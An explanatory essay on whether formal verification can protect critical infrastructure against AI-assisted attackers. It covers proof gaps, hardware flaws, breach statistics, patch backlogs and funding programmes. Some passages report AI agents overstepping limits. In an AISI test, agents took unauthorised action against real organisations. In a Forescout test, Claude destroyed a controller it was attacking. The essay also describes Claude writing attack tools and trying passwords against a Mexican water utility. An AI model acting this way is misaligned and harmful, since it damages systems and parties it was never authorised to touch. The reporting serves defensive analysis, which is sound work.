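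The best remedy is to verify the machine code itself, as the seL4 team did for some processors and Anthropic did for its 123 libraries. This removes the compiler and assembler from the trusted computing base, but the model of the processor must still be trusted. Ho and colleagues reduce the risk of errors in that model by running the special instructions it covers on real chips and comparing the results with the model's. Such tests can't prove that the model is right, but almost any input would have exposed the confusion between "nand" and "and".

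### Faulty tools and unchecked proofs

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington published a study of three verified distributed systems, which keep data consistent across several servers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. In one system, a server could lose data if it crashed while saving a new copy of its state. Eleven of the bugs were in the thin layer of code that connects the verified program to the network and disk, three were in specifications and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the protocols that the proofs covered.

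Fonseca and colleagues then built a testing tool that focuses on these connections, and it automatically found 13 of the 16 bugs. They knew about the bugs when they designed the tool, so it might do worse on a new system.

Verified systems can still fail when nobody runs the proof checker, even if the checker is sound. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) explains how libcrux's false claim about 12-bit numbers survived. The build settings skipped files that were slow to check, a proof script approved everything when full checking was off, and no automatic test turned full checking on. The documentation still listed the file containing the claim as fully verified.

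Skipped checks also hid an error in the specification of ML-KEM, the quantum-resistant method of agreeing on keys. ML-KEM shortens some numbers to d bits and later expands them again. Expanding involves a division by 2^d, and to round to the nearest whole number one first adds half the divisor:

```
standard:       (3329 × x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d, rounded down
specification:  (3329 × x + 1664) / 2^d, rounded down
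```

The number 1,664 is right for the shortening step, which divides by 3,329, but the specification's author used it for both steps. With d = 1 and x = 0, the specification gives 832 instead of 0.

Attempting a complete proof would have exposed the error, because the Rust code used the right formula and nobody could have proved that it matched the wrong one. Symbolic Software argues otherwise, saying that even a complete proof would have shown only that the code matched the wrong formula. The wrong formula and the false claim about 12-bit numbers mattered because users had been told that the code was verified when its proofs had gone unchecked, though neither made libcrux itself malfunction.

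Running every proof after every change prevents skipped checks, but finding faults in the verification tools requires separate tests. In *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, Regehr and Livinskii tested Alive2, which compiler engineers use to check that an optimisation preserves a program's meaning. They generated pairs of functions that they knew behaved differently, so Alive2 had a bug if it approved any pair.

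Tools that translate code into mathematics can also introduce errors. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) identifies three kinds of mismatch between Rust programs and the translations produced by hax, the tool used for libcrux's proofs. Tolmach and Klaus point out that developers can repair a whole class of errors at once in a translator with fixed rules, whereas correcting one AI-written translation doesn't fix the next. Developers can also prove a fixed-rule translator correct, though this is a large project.

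### When hardware leaks or misbehaves

A processor's manual describes what each instruction does to data, but usually not every effect on timing. In January 2018 researchers revealed Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit this gap. Suppose a program tests whether `i < n` before reading from a buffer, to make sure the read stays within it. To save time, the processor predicts the result of the test and carries on before it has the answer. If the prediction was wrong, the processor undoes the work, but it may already have read data beyond the end of the buffer, and that data can affect what remains in the cache. Another program may then be able to infer the data by timing its own memory accesses. The proof that the first program stays within the buffer is still valid, because the proof's model of the processor includes neither predictions nor a cache.

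Proofs can cover processor leaks if the model includes them, and researchers have done this on a small scale. In 2023 a group working on Jasmin, the language behind the Formosa library, added a check for one important kind of Spectre leak and used it to protect fast cryptographic routines with little loss of speed. Other researchers have proved that some small open-source processors leak no more than a stated model allows. Intel, AMD and Arm don't publish the full designs of their chips, so outsiders can't produce such a proof for the processor in an ordinary hospital server.

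Compilers can also add timing leaks, and Bhargavan acknowledges that libcrux, like SymCrypt, has no proof that rules these out. Verified Garbage avoids the problem because its timing proofs are about assembly code. Those proofs still don't cover other physical effects, such as electrical fluctuations, which Buterin notes might be measurable from a few metres away.

Rowhammer, the memory-corrupting attack that Heiser mentions, breaks the assumption that memory keeps its contents until something writes to it. In the first systematic study, in 2014, researchers caused errors in 110 of 129 memory modules. Manufacturers added protections, yet in 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich and Google caused errors in all 15 newer modules they tested from one large manufacturer. A recent memory standard lets chips count accesses to each row and refresh neighbouring rows before errors occur. This could support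 a much stronger guarantee, but existing machines would need new memory.

### Breaches that need no software flaw

Verizon, an American telecoms company, publishes an annual analysis of data breaches. The 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Verizon (2026) found that 31% of breaches began with an attacker exploiting a software vulnerability, making this the most common way in for the first time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* reports that the figure was 20% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share that began with stolen credentials fell from 22% to 13%, according to the password-management company Passwork.

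About 31% of breaches begin with a software flaw, so perfect software would not have blocked the first step in the other 69%. This is close to ARIA's estimate that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of attacks, although that is a share of cost rather than of the number of breaches. Proving only memory safety would have blocked the first step in about 22% of breaches (0.31 × 0.7), if 70% of the exploited flaws were memory errors, as is said of vulnerabilities in general. The true figure could be quite different, because attackers don't choose flaws at random.

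These percentages are only a rough guide to the danger from AI agents. Verizon notes that its data predate the latest models, which find flaws much more easily. The dataset also defines a breach as someone obtaining data without permission, so an attack that only stopped a pump would not count. An attacker who gets in with a password may also go on to exploit a software flaw that verification could have prevented.

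Proof isn't the only way to prevent the 31%, either. Mintz's *2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) describes the exploited vulnerabilities as known, so many victims could have patched them. Hive Security (2026) reports that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on the US government's list of those known to be under attack, and took a median of 43 days.

Physical security keys are a good defence against stolen passwords, because a thief who has only the password can't log in. In 2018 Google said it had confirmed no account takeovers from phishing since early 2017, when it began requiring its more than 85,000 employees to use the keys. A security key doesn't help when an authorised person mistakenly approves a harmful request, as Bybit's staff did. SecurityInfoWatch's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports a rise in attempts to deceive people through their phones.

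According to Hive Security, suppliers played some part in nearly half of the breaches, often alongside another cause. The backdoor planted in xz, a widely used compression tool, shows how a supplier can undermine a proof. A contributor spent about two years gaining the maintainers' trust, then released versions with hidden malicious code in early 2024. An engineer noticed that logins had become about half a second slower and discovered the code before most systems had installed it. One essential piece of it was in the packaged release but not in the public source repository. A proof about the repository could therefore have been valid despite the backdoor, although an attempt to prove the compiled program's full behaviour correct should have failed.

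Physical attacks can bypass software. In April 2013, gunmen shot at a substation near San Jose, California, and damaged 17 transformers, at a cost of more than $15 million. An AI agent would need robots or people to do the same, but it might be able to hire or deceive people. Proofs about a substation's software don't protect against such attacks, so operators also need fences, guards and spare transformers.

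### Can a proof cover the physical world?

A controller that checked the water level before stopping a pump could have protected the pumping station from the intruder with a stolen password. But proving that the controller always keeps the station safe requires a mathematical description of how the water behaves.

Andrew Dickson argues that models of the world will be too poor to support strong guarantees about most serious AI threats, because proofs apply to symbols and the models only approximate reality. Engineers used formal methods to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but their guarantee covered only errors inside the program. By one estimate, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails. Biology is much harder to model. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one exceptionally simple cell, whereas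 a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson adds that a proof about a machine's design doesn't show that a particular machine was built to that design.

Supporters of davidad's gatekeepers reply that a model can be cautious without being complete. It doesn't have to predict the exact temperature if it can correctly predict that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees. They would also monitor the real system and switch to the gatekeeper's backup controller if the measurements left the permitted range. For the main controller, they would then only need to prove that the backup could still recover the system over the next few steps.

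A water tank shows how this works. Suppose the tank is 4 metres deep and the water never rises faster than 0.25 metres a minute. The sensor may be wrong by 0.1 metres, the controller reads it once a minute, and a pump takes up to two minutes to start. Once running, the pump can remove water at least as fast as it arrives. The controller starts the pump whenever the reading reaches 3 metres, even if someone has sent a valid command to stop it. In the worst case, the reading is just under 3 metres when the true level is 3.1. The water then rises for one minute until the next reading and for two more while the pump starts:

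```
highest level = 3.0 + 0.1 + 3 × 0.25 = 3.85 metres
```

The tank never overflows, and nobody had to predict the inflow. But if a storm raises the water by 0.4 metres a minute, the same calculation gives 4.3 metres and the tank can overflow. A monitor might notice the faster rise in time to close an inlet. An intruder who can falsify the sensor's readings would defeat the controller and any monitor that relies on the same sensor.

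Engineers could allow for a worse storm by assuming a faster rise, but the pump would then have to start earlier. With an assumed rise of 1.3 metres a minute, it would have to start before the reading reached zero, so in practice it could never stop. A cautious model is useful only if its limits are also fairly tight. Engineers can often find such limits for tanks, transformers and pipes. For an unfamiliar virus, biologists might be able to say only that its effects would lie between nothing and a pandemic, and a gatekeeper using that model would have to refuse every order.

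## Can fixed defences keep pace with attackers that keep improving?

Unlike a storm that overfills a water tank, an attacker can study the tank's controller and search for the kinds of gaps that have made verified systems fail before, such as unproved code or a wrong model of the processor. AI agents are quickly getting better at this kind of search. A proof doesn't improve by itself, so it has to protect against next year's attackers as well as it does against today's.

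### Attack skill in the laboratory

On 7 April Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not release to the public. It also announced Project Glasswing, in which companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase would use the model to secure important software before attackers had a similar one. Anthropic said AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws.

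Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. Finding a missing bounds check requires noticing that the code never tests the length of its input, while exploiting it requires working out an input that overwrites memory so precisely that the machine runs the attacker's instructions instead of crashing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in models since early 2025 (with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

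The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws made public was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free computing, so the organisations may simply have searched harder. The model found little in curl, a widely used data-transfer program that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. Only one of the five flaws it reported was real, and it was minor. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the newer model's main advantage may be fewer false alarms.

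An intruder also has to move through a network. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes how AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, tests this on two simulated networks. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on the first, a corporate network, in 6 of 10 attempts. It completed a seven-step attack on the second, an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, and was the first model to do so. An earlier version had got stuck on the ordinary office computers in front of the control system, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The networks were small, nobody was defending or monitoring them, and the agents started with access to them.

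The security company Forescout tested Claude on a real programmable logic controller, a small, rugged computer that operates equipment such as valves and pumps. The researchers had a working attack on one model and asked Claude to adapt it to a similar one. The attack used the simplest kind of buffer overflow, which was possible because the controller's file-transfer software never checked the length of a username. Claude succeeded, but only with a lot of expert help, and the last stage alone took eight and a half hours and cost $536. Claude then permanently ruined the controller while trying to extend the attack.

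Forescout admits that an expert might have done the job faster without AI. However, most of the work was done with Claude Opus 4.6, an older and weaker model than Mythos Preview, so newer models would probably need less help. TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* points out that a cost of $500 might put off ordinary criminals, who have easier targets, but not a state.

Agents don't always stay inside such tests. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* reports that in 10 of 122 runs of one AISI exercise, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet.

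### Attacks on real infrastructure

The best-documented attempt to attack critical infrastructure with AI took place in January 2026, when an unknown intruder broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility for Monterrey, Mexico. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 files from the intrusion, most of them attack scripts written by AI. Claude did most of the technical work, and OpenAI's models analysed the stolen data. Claude wrote a 17,000-line attack program and kept improving it based on what worked on that network.

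The intruder had shown no interest in operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. But while exploring the office network, Claude found a server that linked that network to the utility's industrial systems, identified it as a valuable target and looked for a way in. It read the manufacturer's manuals, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them all. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder reached the control systems.

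The techniques were all well known, and Dragos concluded that current models give attackers no new abilities against industrial equipment. The models do save attackers a lot of time. Claude identified the link to the industrial systems within hours, much faster than an intruder normally would, and supplied knowledge that this intruder seems to have lacked.

In August, NSA (2026), CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned that attackers were using AI-written scripts against Siemens controllers in American factories, power plants and water systems. According to the full advisory, the attackers use internet scanning services to find exposed controllers with outdated software. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI describes the activity as mostly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. Attackers have disrupted American water facilities through exposed controllers.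 Forescout cites those attacks as evidence that they don't need a sophisticated exploit when a controller is open to the internet.

So far, AI agents have done far more in laboratories than against real infrastructure. This is only partly reassuring, because investigators learn about real attacks months late and miss some altogether, and because the models in the Monterrey case were older than Mythos Preview.

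### What attacker skill can't change

Suppose somebody has proved that a program has property F under assumptions A. While A holds, F holds, however skilled the attacker is. If the program does harm anyway, either one of the assumptions was false or F didn't rule out that kind of harm. Therefore:

```
P(harm) ≤ P(A is false) + P(harm while F holds)
```

If a parser at a pumping station is proven never to write outside its buffer, an attacker who can try a thousand times as many malformed messages gains nothing, because none of them can make it do so. An attack can still succeed if one of the proof's assumptions is false, for example because the processor is faulty, or if it uses something the theorem doesn't cover, such as a valid command to stop the pump.

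Both of those risks can still grow as attackers improve. A sufficiently capable AI might solve the mathematical problem that TLS relies on for its security. A skilled attacker can also make an assumption false, as Rowhammer does by corrupting memory. Other assumptions are already false without anyone knowing. If a proof uses a wrong description of one processor instruction, a better attacker is more likely to notice the error. A proof therefore doesn't fix the level of risk permanently, but it greatly reduces the number of places where extra skill helps an attacker.

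Defenders can also make lasting progress on the assumptions their proofs rely on. If researchers find a mistake in the formal definition of an Arm processor, they can correct it and recheck every proof that depends on it, whereas fixing an ordinary bug usually repairs only one program.

Detection works differently, because each side can adapt to the other. Monitoring software looks for activity that resembles an attack, so attackers try to look harmless. The attackers who targeted the Siemens controllers disguised their scripts as legitimate monitoring tools. If defenders learn to recognise the disguise, the attackers can change it, and an AI agent can produce new versions until one goes undetected. Such variations don't help against a correct bounds check, which rejects every message that would exceed the bounds.

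Heiser calls intrusion detection "an admission of defeat", because it helps only after someone has broken in. Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial networks, argues that prevention alone will become less effective as AI improves. Each is right about different attacks. At Monterrey, Claude tried many passwords on one server, which monitoring could easily have noticed. If one of them had been correct, no proof about the server's software would have kept the intruder out. AI can also help with this kind of detection. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone had taken over a customer's email account.

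### The cheapest way in

An attacker who only wants to get in will take the cheapest route. If the routes cost c₁, c₂ and so on, then:

```
cost of attack = min(c₁, c₂, ..., cₙ)
```

Suppose there are three ways to take over a pumping station:

| Route | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|
| Steal a password | $500 |
| Exploit a software flaw | $5,000 |
| Bribe an employee | $50,000 |

If the water company verifies its software perfectly, it closes the second route, but the attack still costs $500. If it first gives its staff physical security keys, the cost rises to $5,000, and verification then raises it to $50,000. Verification therefore adds either nothing or $45,000 to the cost of an attack, depending on what else the company has done.

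*You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, from the formal methods company Galois, cites the Monterrey intrusion as a reason to adopt formal verification. But according to Dragos, such intrusions rely on familiar weaknesses like poor passwords and careless connections between office and industrial networks. A utility with those weaknesses should fix them first. Many controllers also accept commands from anyone who can reach them and uses the manufacturer's ordinary protocol. Verifying such a controller's software would achieve little if its specification allowed commands from anyone on the internet.

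AI also reduces the costs, but probably not all equally. Suppose it makes software flaws a hundred times cheaper to exploit, so the second route costs $50, while passwords and bribes cost the same as before. Software is now the cheapest way in, and verifying it immediately raises the cost of an attack from $50 to $500. In Verizon's figures, software flaws have overtaken stolen credentials as a way in, which is consistent with such a shift. But AI also writes convincing messages to trick employees, so passwords may become cheaper to steal as well.

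Nobody can fill in such a table reliably for a real company. Published estimates of the cost of an attack vary by a factor of a million (Lohn, 2025, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*). Which routes are easy also depends on the attacker. A state may find bribery easy, while an AI agent acting by itself may find it easier to search code than to recruit someone. A defender who doesn't know which attacker to expect has to harden every route that any of them would find easy.

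### A hundred components

A real system also has many programs that an attacker could try. Suppose it has 100 components, each with a 1% chance of containing a flaw the attacker can use. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one component has a usable flaw is:

```
1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%
```

If every component can control all the others, one flaw is enough to compromise the whole system. Verification then reduces the risk only slowly. Suppose 90 of 100 components have perfect proofs and each of the other ten has an independent 1% chance of being compromised. The attacker still has a 1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10% chance of taking over the system.

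Isolation changes how much a flaw costs. If a kernel such as seL4 keeps the components apart, an intruder who takes over the program that prints reports can spoil the reports but can't touch the pumps. On average the attacker still gets one component in a hundred, but it probably won't be an important one. The table also shows what happens if attackers improve until each component has a 5% chance of containing a flaw they can use:

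| | 1% per component | 5% per component |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing everything, without isolation | 63% | 99% |
| Chance of losing the pump controller, with isolation | 1% | 5% |
| Chance of losing both the controller and its backup, with isolation | 0.01% | 0.25% |

Isolation therefore helps even when most of the software is unverified, which is the reasoning behind Buterin's secure core. But every risk in the table rises as attackers improve. The chance of losing both the controller and its backup is still the smallest, but it grows by the largest factor, 25, because the attacker is now more likely to defeat each of them.

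The last two rows also assume that the isolation never fails. If an ordinary kernel provides it, and that kernel has a 5% chance of a usable flaw, the chance of losing everything is 5% however secure the components are. The kernel is therefore the best thing to verify first. The pump controller comes next, because a proof about its code would keep its risk from rising as attackers get better at finding flaws. The other 99 components matter much less.

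The weakest assumption here is that flaws in different components are independent. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, a review of AI risks to critical infrastructure, that shared software and shared AI models can make otherwise separate organisations fail together. If all 100 components use the same library and it has a 1% chance of a flaw, the chance of any breach is 1%, compared with 63% if the flaws were independent. But if the library is flawed, the attacker can breach all 100 at once, including the controller and its backup. That may be a good trade-off for a single company, but a country whose water companies all use the same controller has a small chance of losing every water supply on the same day.

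Shared software is a risk for verified systems too. If thousands of utilities install the same verified kernel and one of its assumptions turns out to be false, they are all exposed. But widely shared components are also the most worth verifying, since every user benefits from the same work. Thapa and colleagues recommend also limiting the damage by restricting what each system may do and keeping a way to undo its actions.

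### Does AI favour attack or defence?

The offence-defence balance compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to prevent this. In land warfare, a traditional rule of thumb is that an invader needs three times as many troops as the defender. Scholars have disagreed for decades about whether hacking favours the attacker instead, as many people believe.

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, along with 48 other claims about what such conflict is like. He asked how AI would affect each one and listed 44 likely effects. These effects do not all favour the same side, and Lohn concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer. He calls the individual judgements preliminary, and thinks it more useful to ask how to shift the balance towards defence than to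 decide which side it favours.

Proof would clearly change some of the advantages Lohn lists. Defenders have the advantage of building the systems that attackers target, and verification lets them build parts of those systems without certain kinds of flaw. It also weakens the attacker's advantage of needing only one success, but it does not affect the attacker's freedom to choose whom to strike and when. Lohn also counts the time an attack takes as an advantage for defenders, and the Monterrey intrusion suggests that AI is already reducing that advantage.

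For the narrower contest of searching for flaws, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe offered a more definite answer in 2019. They asked what happens when both sides invest more, and argued that extra investment can help attackers at first and defenders later. Ammann's argument about patching has already supplied an example, in which attackers and defenders search separately for 100 flaws. If each side finds any given flaw with probability p, the number that attackers know about and defenders have missed is, on average:

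```
100 × p × (1 − p)
```

This comes to 9 when p is 10%, rises to 25 at 50%, then falls to 9 at 90% and 1 at 99%. Better tools mostly help attackers while both sides search badly, because defenders still miss most of what attackers find, but defenders catch nearly everything once both sides search well.

This assumes that defenders repair every flaw they find. Suppose they repair only a share q of them in time. Attackers can then use:

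```
100 × p × (1 − p × q)
```

| Share of found flaws repaired in time (q) | p = 10% | p = 50% | p = 90% | p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 25 | 9 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 38 | 50 | 50 |
| 12% | 10 | 47 | 80 | 87 |

If q is 50% or less, the number never falls as p rises, because the expression peaks at p = 1/(2q) and p can't exceed 1. Better search tools then always help attackers. The hopeful half of Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument therefore depends on repairs at least as much as on searching. A proof instead reduces the 100 flaws themselves, to zero for the properties and code it covers, so p and q no longer matter there.

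### Could defenders find every flaw?

Mozilla and Buterin both argue that software contains a finite number of flaws, so defenders can eventually find them all. If they are right, there is less need for proof, because enough searching would achieve much the same result.

Firefox itself was far from that point in spring 2026, when a better model could still find many more flaws. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Galois reports that 423 security bugs were fixed in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined.

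The results from curl are more encouraging. Its code is much smaller and has been examined very thoroughly, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in it. Of 34 later published reports from Anthropic, curl's maintainers had rejected 19 by November, confirmed six as minor flaws and not yet assessed the other nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Intensive searching does seem to run out of serious flaws to find in a small program. But a different model might still find some that all the earlier tools missed, and nobody could tell in advance whether it would.

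Programmers also keep adding code. Suppose each new version of a program adds 20 flaws, and the developers then repair 90% of all the flaws present. The number left after each round settles at about two (10% of 22) and never reaches zero, even after hundreds of repairs. Two unknown flaws would be an excellent result for most software, but in the kernel that isolates everything else, they might be enough to compromise the whole system.

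### The case against "patch and pray"

In *ML accelerates the cyber arms race* (2022), written before AI models were much good at attacking or defending software, Heiser predicted that machine learning would help attackers more than defenders. He assumed for the sake of argument that both sides would find flaws equally fast. But defenders must also repair the flaws they find, and he expected people to keep doing the analysis, rewriting, testing and installation at the old speed. He thought defenders should still use AI, but only to gain time to build systems whose security they could prove.

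The first months of Project Glasswing support much of this. By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, and Anthropic said the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and repairing them. It had told open-source maintainers about 530 serious flaws. They had repaired 75, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

However, Heiser was too pessimistic about companies repairing their own code. Companies used Claude to repair more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to the companies fixing their own code, whereas most open-source projects depend on volunteers and take longer to coordinate. Heiser also wrote that machine learning would not scale up proofs "for us". That now looks wrong, because AI has recently produced proofs about existing software.

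Matthew Fernandez pointed out in a comment on Heiser's article that attackers can use verification tools too, for instance to work out which inputs lead a program to a vulnerable line. Claude found hundreds of bugs while trying to prove that open-source libraries couldn't crash, and an attacker could attempt the same proofs and keep the bugs secret. As proofs become easier, software that no defender has tried to verify is therefore in more danger. But an attacker gains nothing by trying to disprove a true theorem.

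### The patch gap

By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had listed 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. Outside security companies had checked 6,376 of these and judged 94.2% to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, and the projects had released repairs for 629, or about 12%. The last row of the table above comes from these figures, which are only a rough guide to how many flaws stay open. Many of the reports were recent and some may have been false alarms, so the repaired share could rise. However, even a repaired flaw stays open for users who have not installed the repair.

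VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, counts nearly 12,000 new findings between early September and early November but only 15 more repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that VulnCheck's repair count includes only the 217 entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public list, rather than all 629 repairs. It adds that the 94.2% figure applies only to the one-sixth of findings that outsiders had checked.

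VulnCheck reports that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. This is reassuring, since most flaws that defenders find and publish apparently never lead to an attack. But the count excludes attacks that nobody noticed. An attacker also doesn't need hundreds of flaws, and the two exploited ones may have done more damage than the other 440 would have.

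The people who write the repairs are under strain. *The next circle of security hell* (Górny, 2026), by a maintainer of Gentoo, a version of Linux, describes projects flooded with reports from "everyone and their chatbot". After discarding the worthless reports, maintainers still have to decide how serious each flaw is and whether a proposed repair works without breaking something else. Severity is easy to misjudge because it often depends on how other people use the program. According to KIberblick, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public since late October, because of the "avalanche" it was receiving. This saves its maintainers work, but anyone can read a public report before the repair exists.

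Attackers can also learn from a patch by comparing the old code with the new to see what was wrong, then attack everyone who hasn't updated. The software industry normally waits about 45 days after a patch appears before publishing the details of a flaw. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that such delays now protect people less, because AI agents can turn small public clues into working attacks.

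A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Once a repair is public:

```
days exposed = days to install the repair − days to build an attack from it
```

An organisation that needs 43 days to install a repair, the median in Hive Security's figures, is exposed for 13 days if building an attack takes 30. If an AI agent builds the attack in one day, the exposure more than triples to 42 days, although the organisation's staff work as fast as before. Installing every repair within two weeks would bring the exposure back to 13 days, but a water company may have to stop its pumps to update a controller, and it can't do that every fortnight.

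Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, so that a fake bank website looked genuine. wolfSSL's developers have repaired the library, but many of those devices will get the repair only if their manufacturers send out an update and the owners install it. An attempt to prove that wolfSSL accepts only valid certificates would have failed at the faulty code and exposed the mistake. If the developers had completed such a proof before releasing the library, the devices would not have needed this update.

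## Will the operators of critical infrastructure install verified software?

Verified software protects only the machines that run it, and owners can be slow to install even a free patch. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted about a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals, two months after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw the worm exploited. Switching to verified software is usually harder than installing a patch, because the new program may not work with everything that relied on the old one.

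### Why proved code goes unused

Researchers spent about ten years developing miTLS, the verified version of TLS, yet OpenSSL remains far more popular. One reason, according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, is that the functions programs call in miTLS are very different from those in OpenSSL, so anyone switching would have to rewrite every program that calls the library. Firefox's developers could adopt HACL\* more easily because they could put its verified routines behind functions that the browser already used. Even then, the generated code didn't match their usual style, which made it harder to adopt.

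Verified programs can also be slower. Code compiled with CompCert sometimes runs more slowly because CompCert lacks some of the aggressive optimisations that other compilers use, which nobody has yet proved correct. But engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, found that proofs gave them the confidence to try optimisations they would otherwise have considered too risky.

The work of maintaining proofs deters other users. When the seL4 team added one feature to the kernel, repairing the proofs took about a person-year, according to Donaldson. Dafny's automatic solver avoids much of that manual work, but it relies on rules of thumb and can be unpredictable. Renaming a variable doesn't change what the program does, but it may make the solver run out of time on a proof it could complete before. AWS engineers reported that this problem grew with their code until it delayed releases. Donaldson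 expects AI to leave fewer people with deep expertise and many more who know enough to be effective, which would help with routine maintenance but less with deciding what a system should guarantee.

Somebody also has to pay for the proofs. Suppose a proof about a free library costs $50,000 and saves each of 10,000 companies $20 a year in expected losses. Together the companies gain $200,000 a year, but none of them would spend $50,000 to save $20 a year, and the library's maintainers gain almost nothing. Even if AI cuts the cost to $3,000, no single company has a reason to pay.

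A large supplier can overcome most of these obstacles. In December 2025 AWS announced verified software that keeps customers' virtual machines apart on its new Graviton5 servers (Mulligan 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine*). AWS owns the servers, so it benefits directly from the proofs it pays for. Its customers get the protection by renting a server and don't need to understand the proofs. Microsoft's verified parsers similarly reached people through Hyper-V, a product they already used.

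### Old equipment and short shutdowns

A pump controller may stay in service for 20 years, often longer than its manufacturer keeps updating it. A verified kernel might not run on the controller's processor, and the utility probably doesn't have the source code for the program it would need to replace.

Even a willing operator has to wait for a change window, a scheduled period in which staff may alter a system, as *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* mentions. Suppose a treatment works has two windows a year, and a new controller needs one for a trial, another to fix any problems and a third for the final switch. The final switch then comes a year after the trial, even if the software is free.

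Hospitals also can't freely change the software in a scanner or an infusion pump. In the United States, the manufacturer may need new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A change that only improves security usually doesn't need clearance, but replacing the operating system could. A proof that the new version behaves like the old one might make clearance easier to get, if regulators accepted the proof.

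Money is short too. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of which serve fewer than 10,000 people. Few of these small systems can afford a security specialist, and fewer still could judge whether a formal specification was any good. In *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, Micah Steffenson of Idaho National Laboratory, an American government research centre, points out that financial incentives make matters worse, because connecting equipment saves money immediately, while resilience is almost impossible to value until someone needs it.

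ARIA favours add-on components at the edge of a network because existing code is old and shutdowns are short. For example, staff could connect a gateway in front of a pump controller during one short shutdown and remove it if it caused trouble.

### The programmes paying for verified components

ARIA opened its £20 million call on 20 May 2026, after changing its strategy. It planned to give £2.5–3.5 million to each of three to six "blue teams" that build and verify components, and £2–3 million to one independent red team that attacks those components. In each eight-week sprint, the blue teams build for six weeks, the red team attacks for one, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing a new target. The red team can watch the blue teams' work throughout, so it already knows each system before its attack week begins.

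A blue team would typically have two to four people and could spend up to £200,000 on computing per eight-week sprint. Three engineers earning £100,000 a year would cost about £46,000 in wages over that time, so running the AI could cost more than four times as much as their wages.

ARIA also tries to keep the results from going largely unused, as miTLS did. It won't fund a project that has no plausible route to use, and it introduces teams to infrastructure operators who can say whether a specification is realistic. Teams must publish their specifications and proofs. If a team takes no steps towards putting its software to use within 12 months of finishing, ARIA may give the commercial rights to someone else or require the team to release the code.

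ARIA is now funding eight projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It is too early to judge them. The first sprint was due to begin on 1 September, so only one full sprint could have finished by early December, and ARIA does not appear to have published any red-team results. The programme runs until November 2027, and more teams may join. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives 31 October as the deadline for the autumn round, with decisions due on 30 November.

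Donaldson is running one of the funded projects, Keystone, with colleagues at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland. They want to verify the software that runs language models for many customers at once. A fault there could leak one customer's questions to another or cut off everyone who depends on the model. The software has an unusually clear specification, because the model's prediction of the next token is a mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text. To run fast, the software processes many requests together and reuses earlier calculations, and the team has to prove that it still computes that function. Computers round fractions as they go, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. The specification will have to fix the order or state how large a difference is acceptable.

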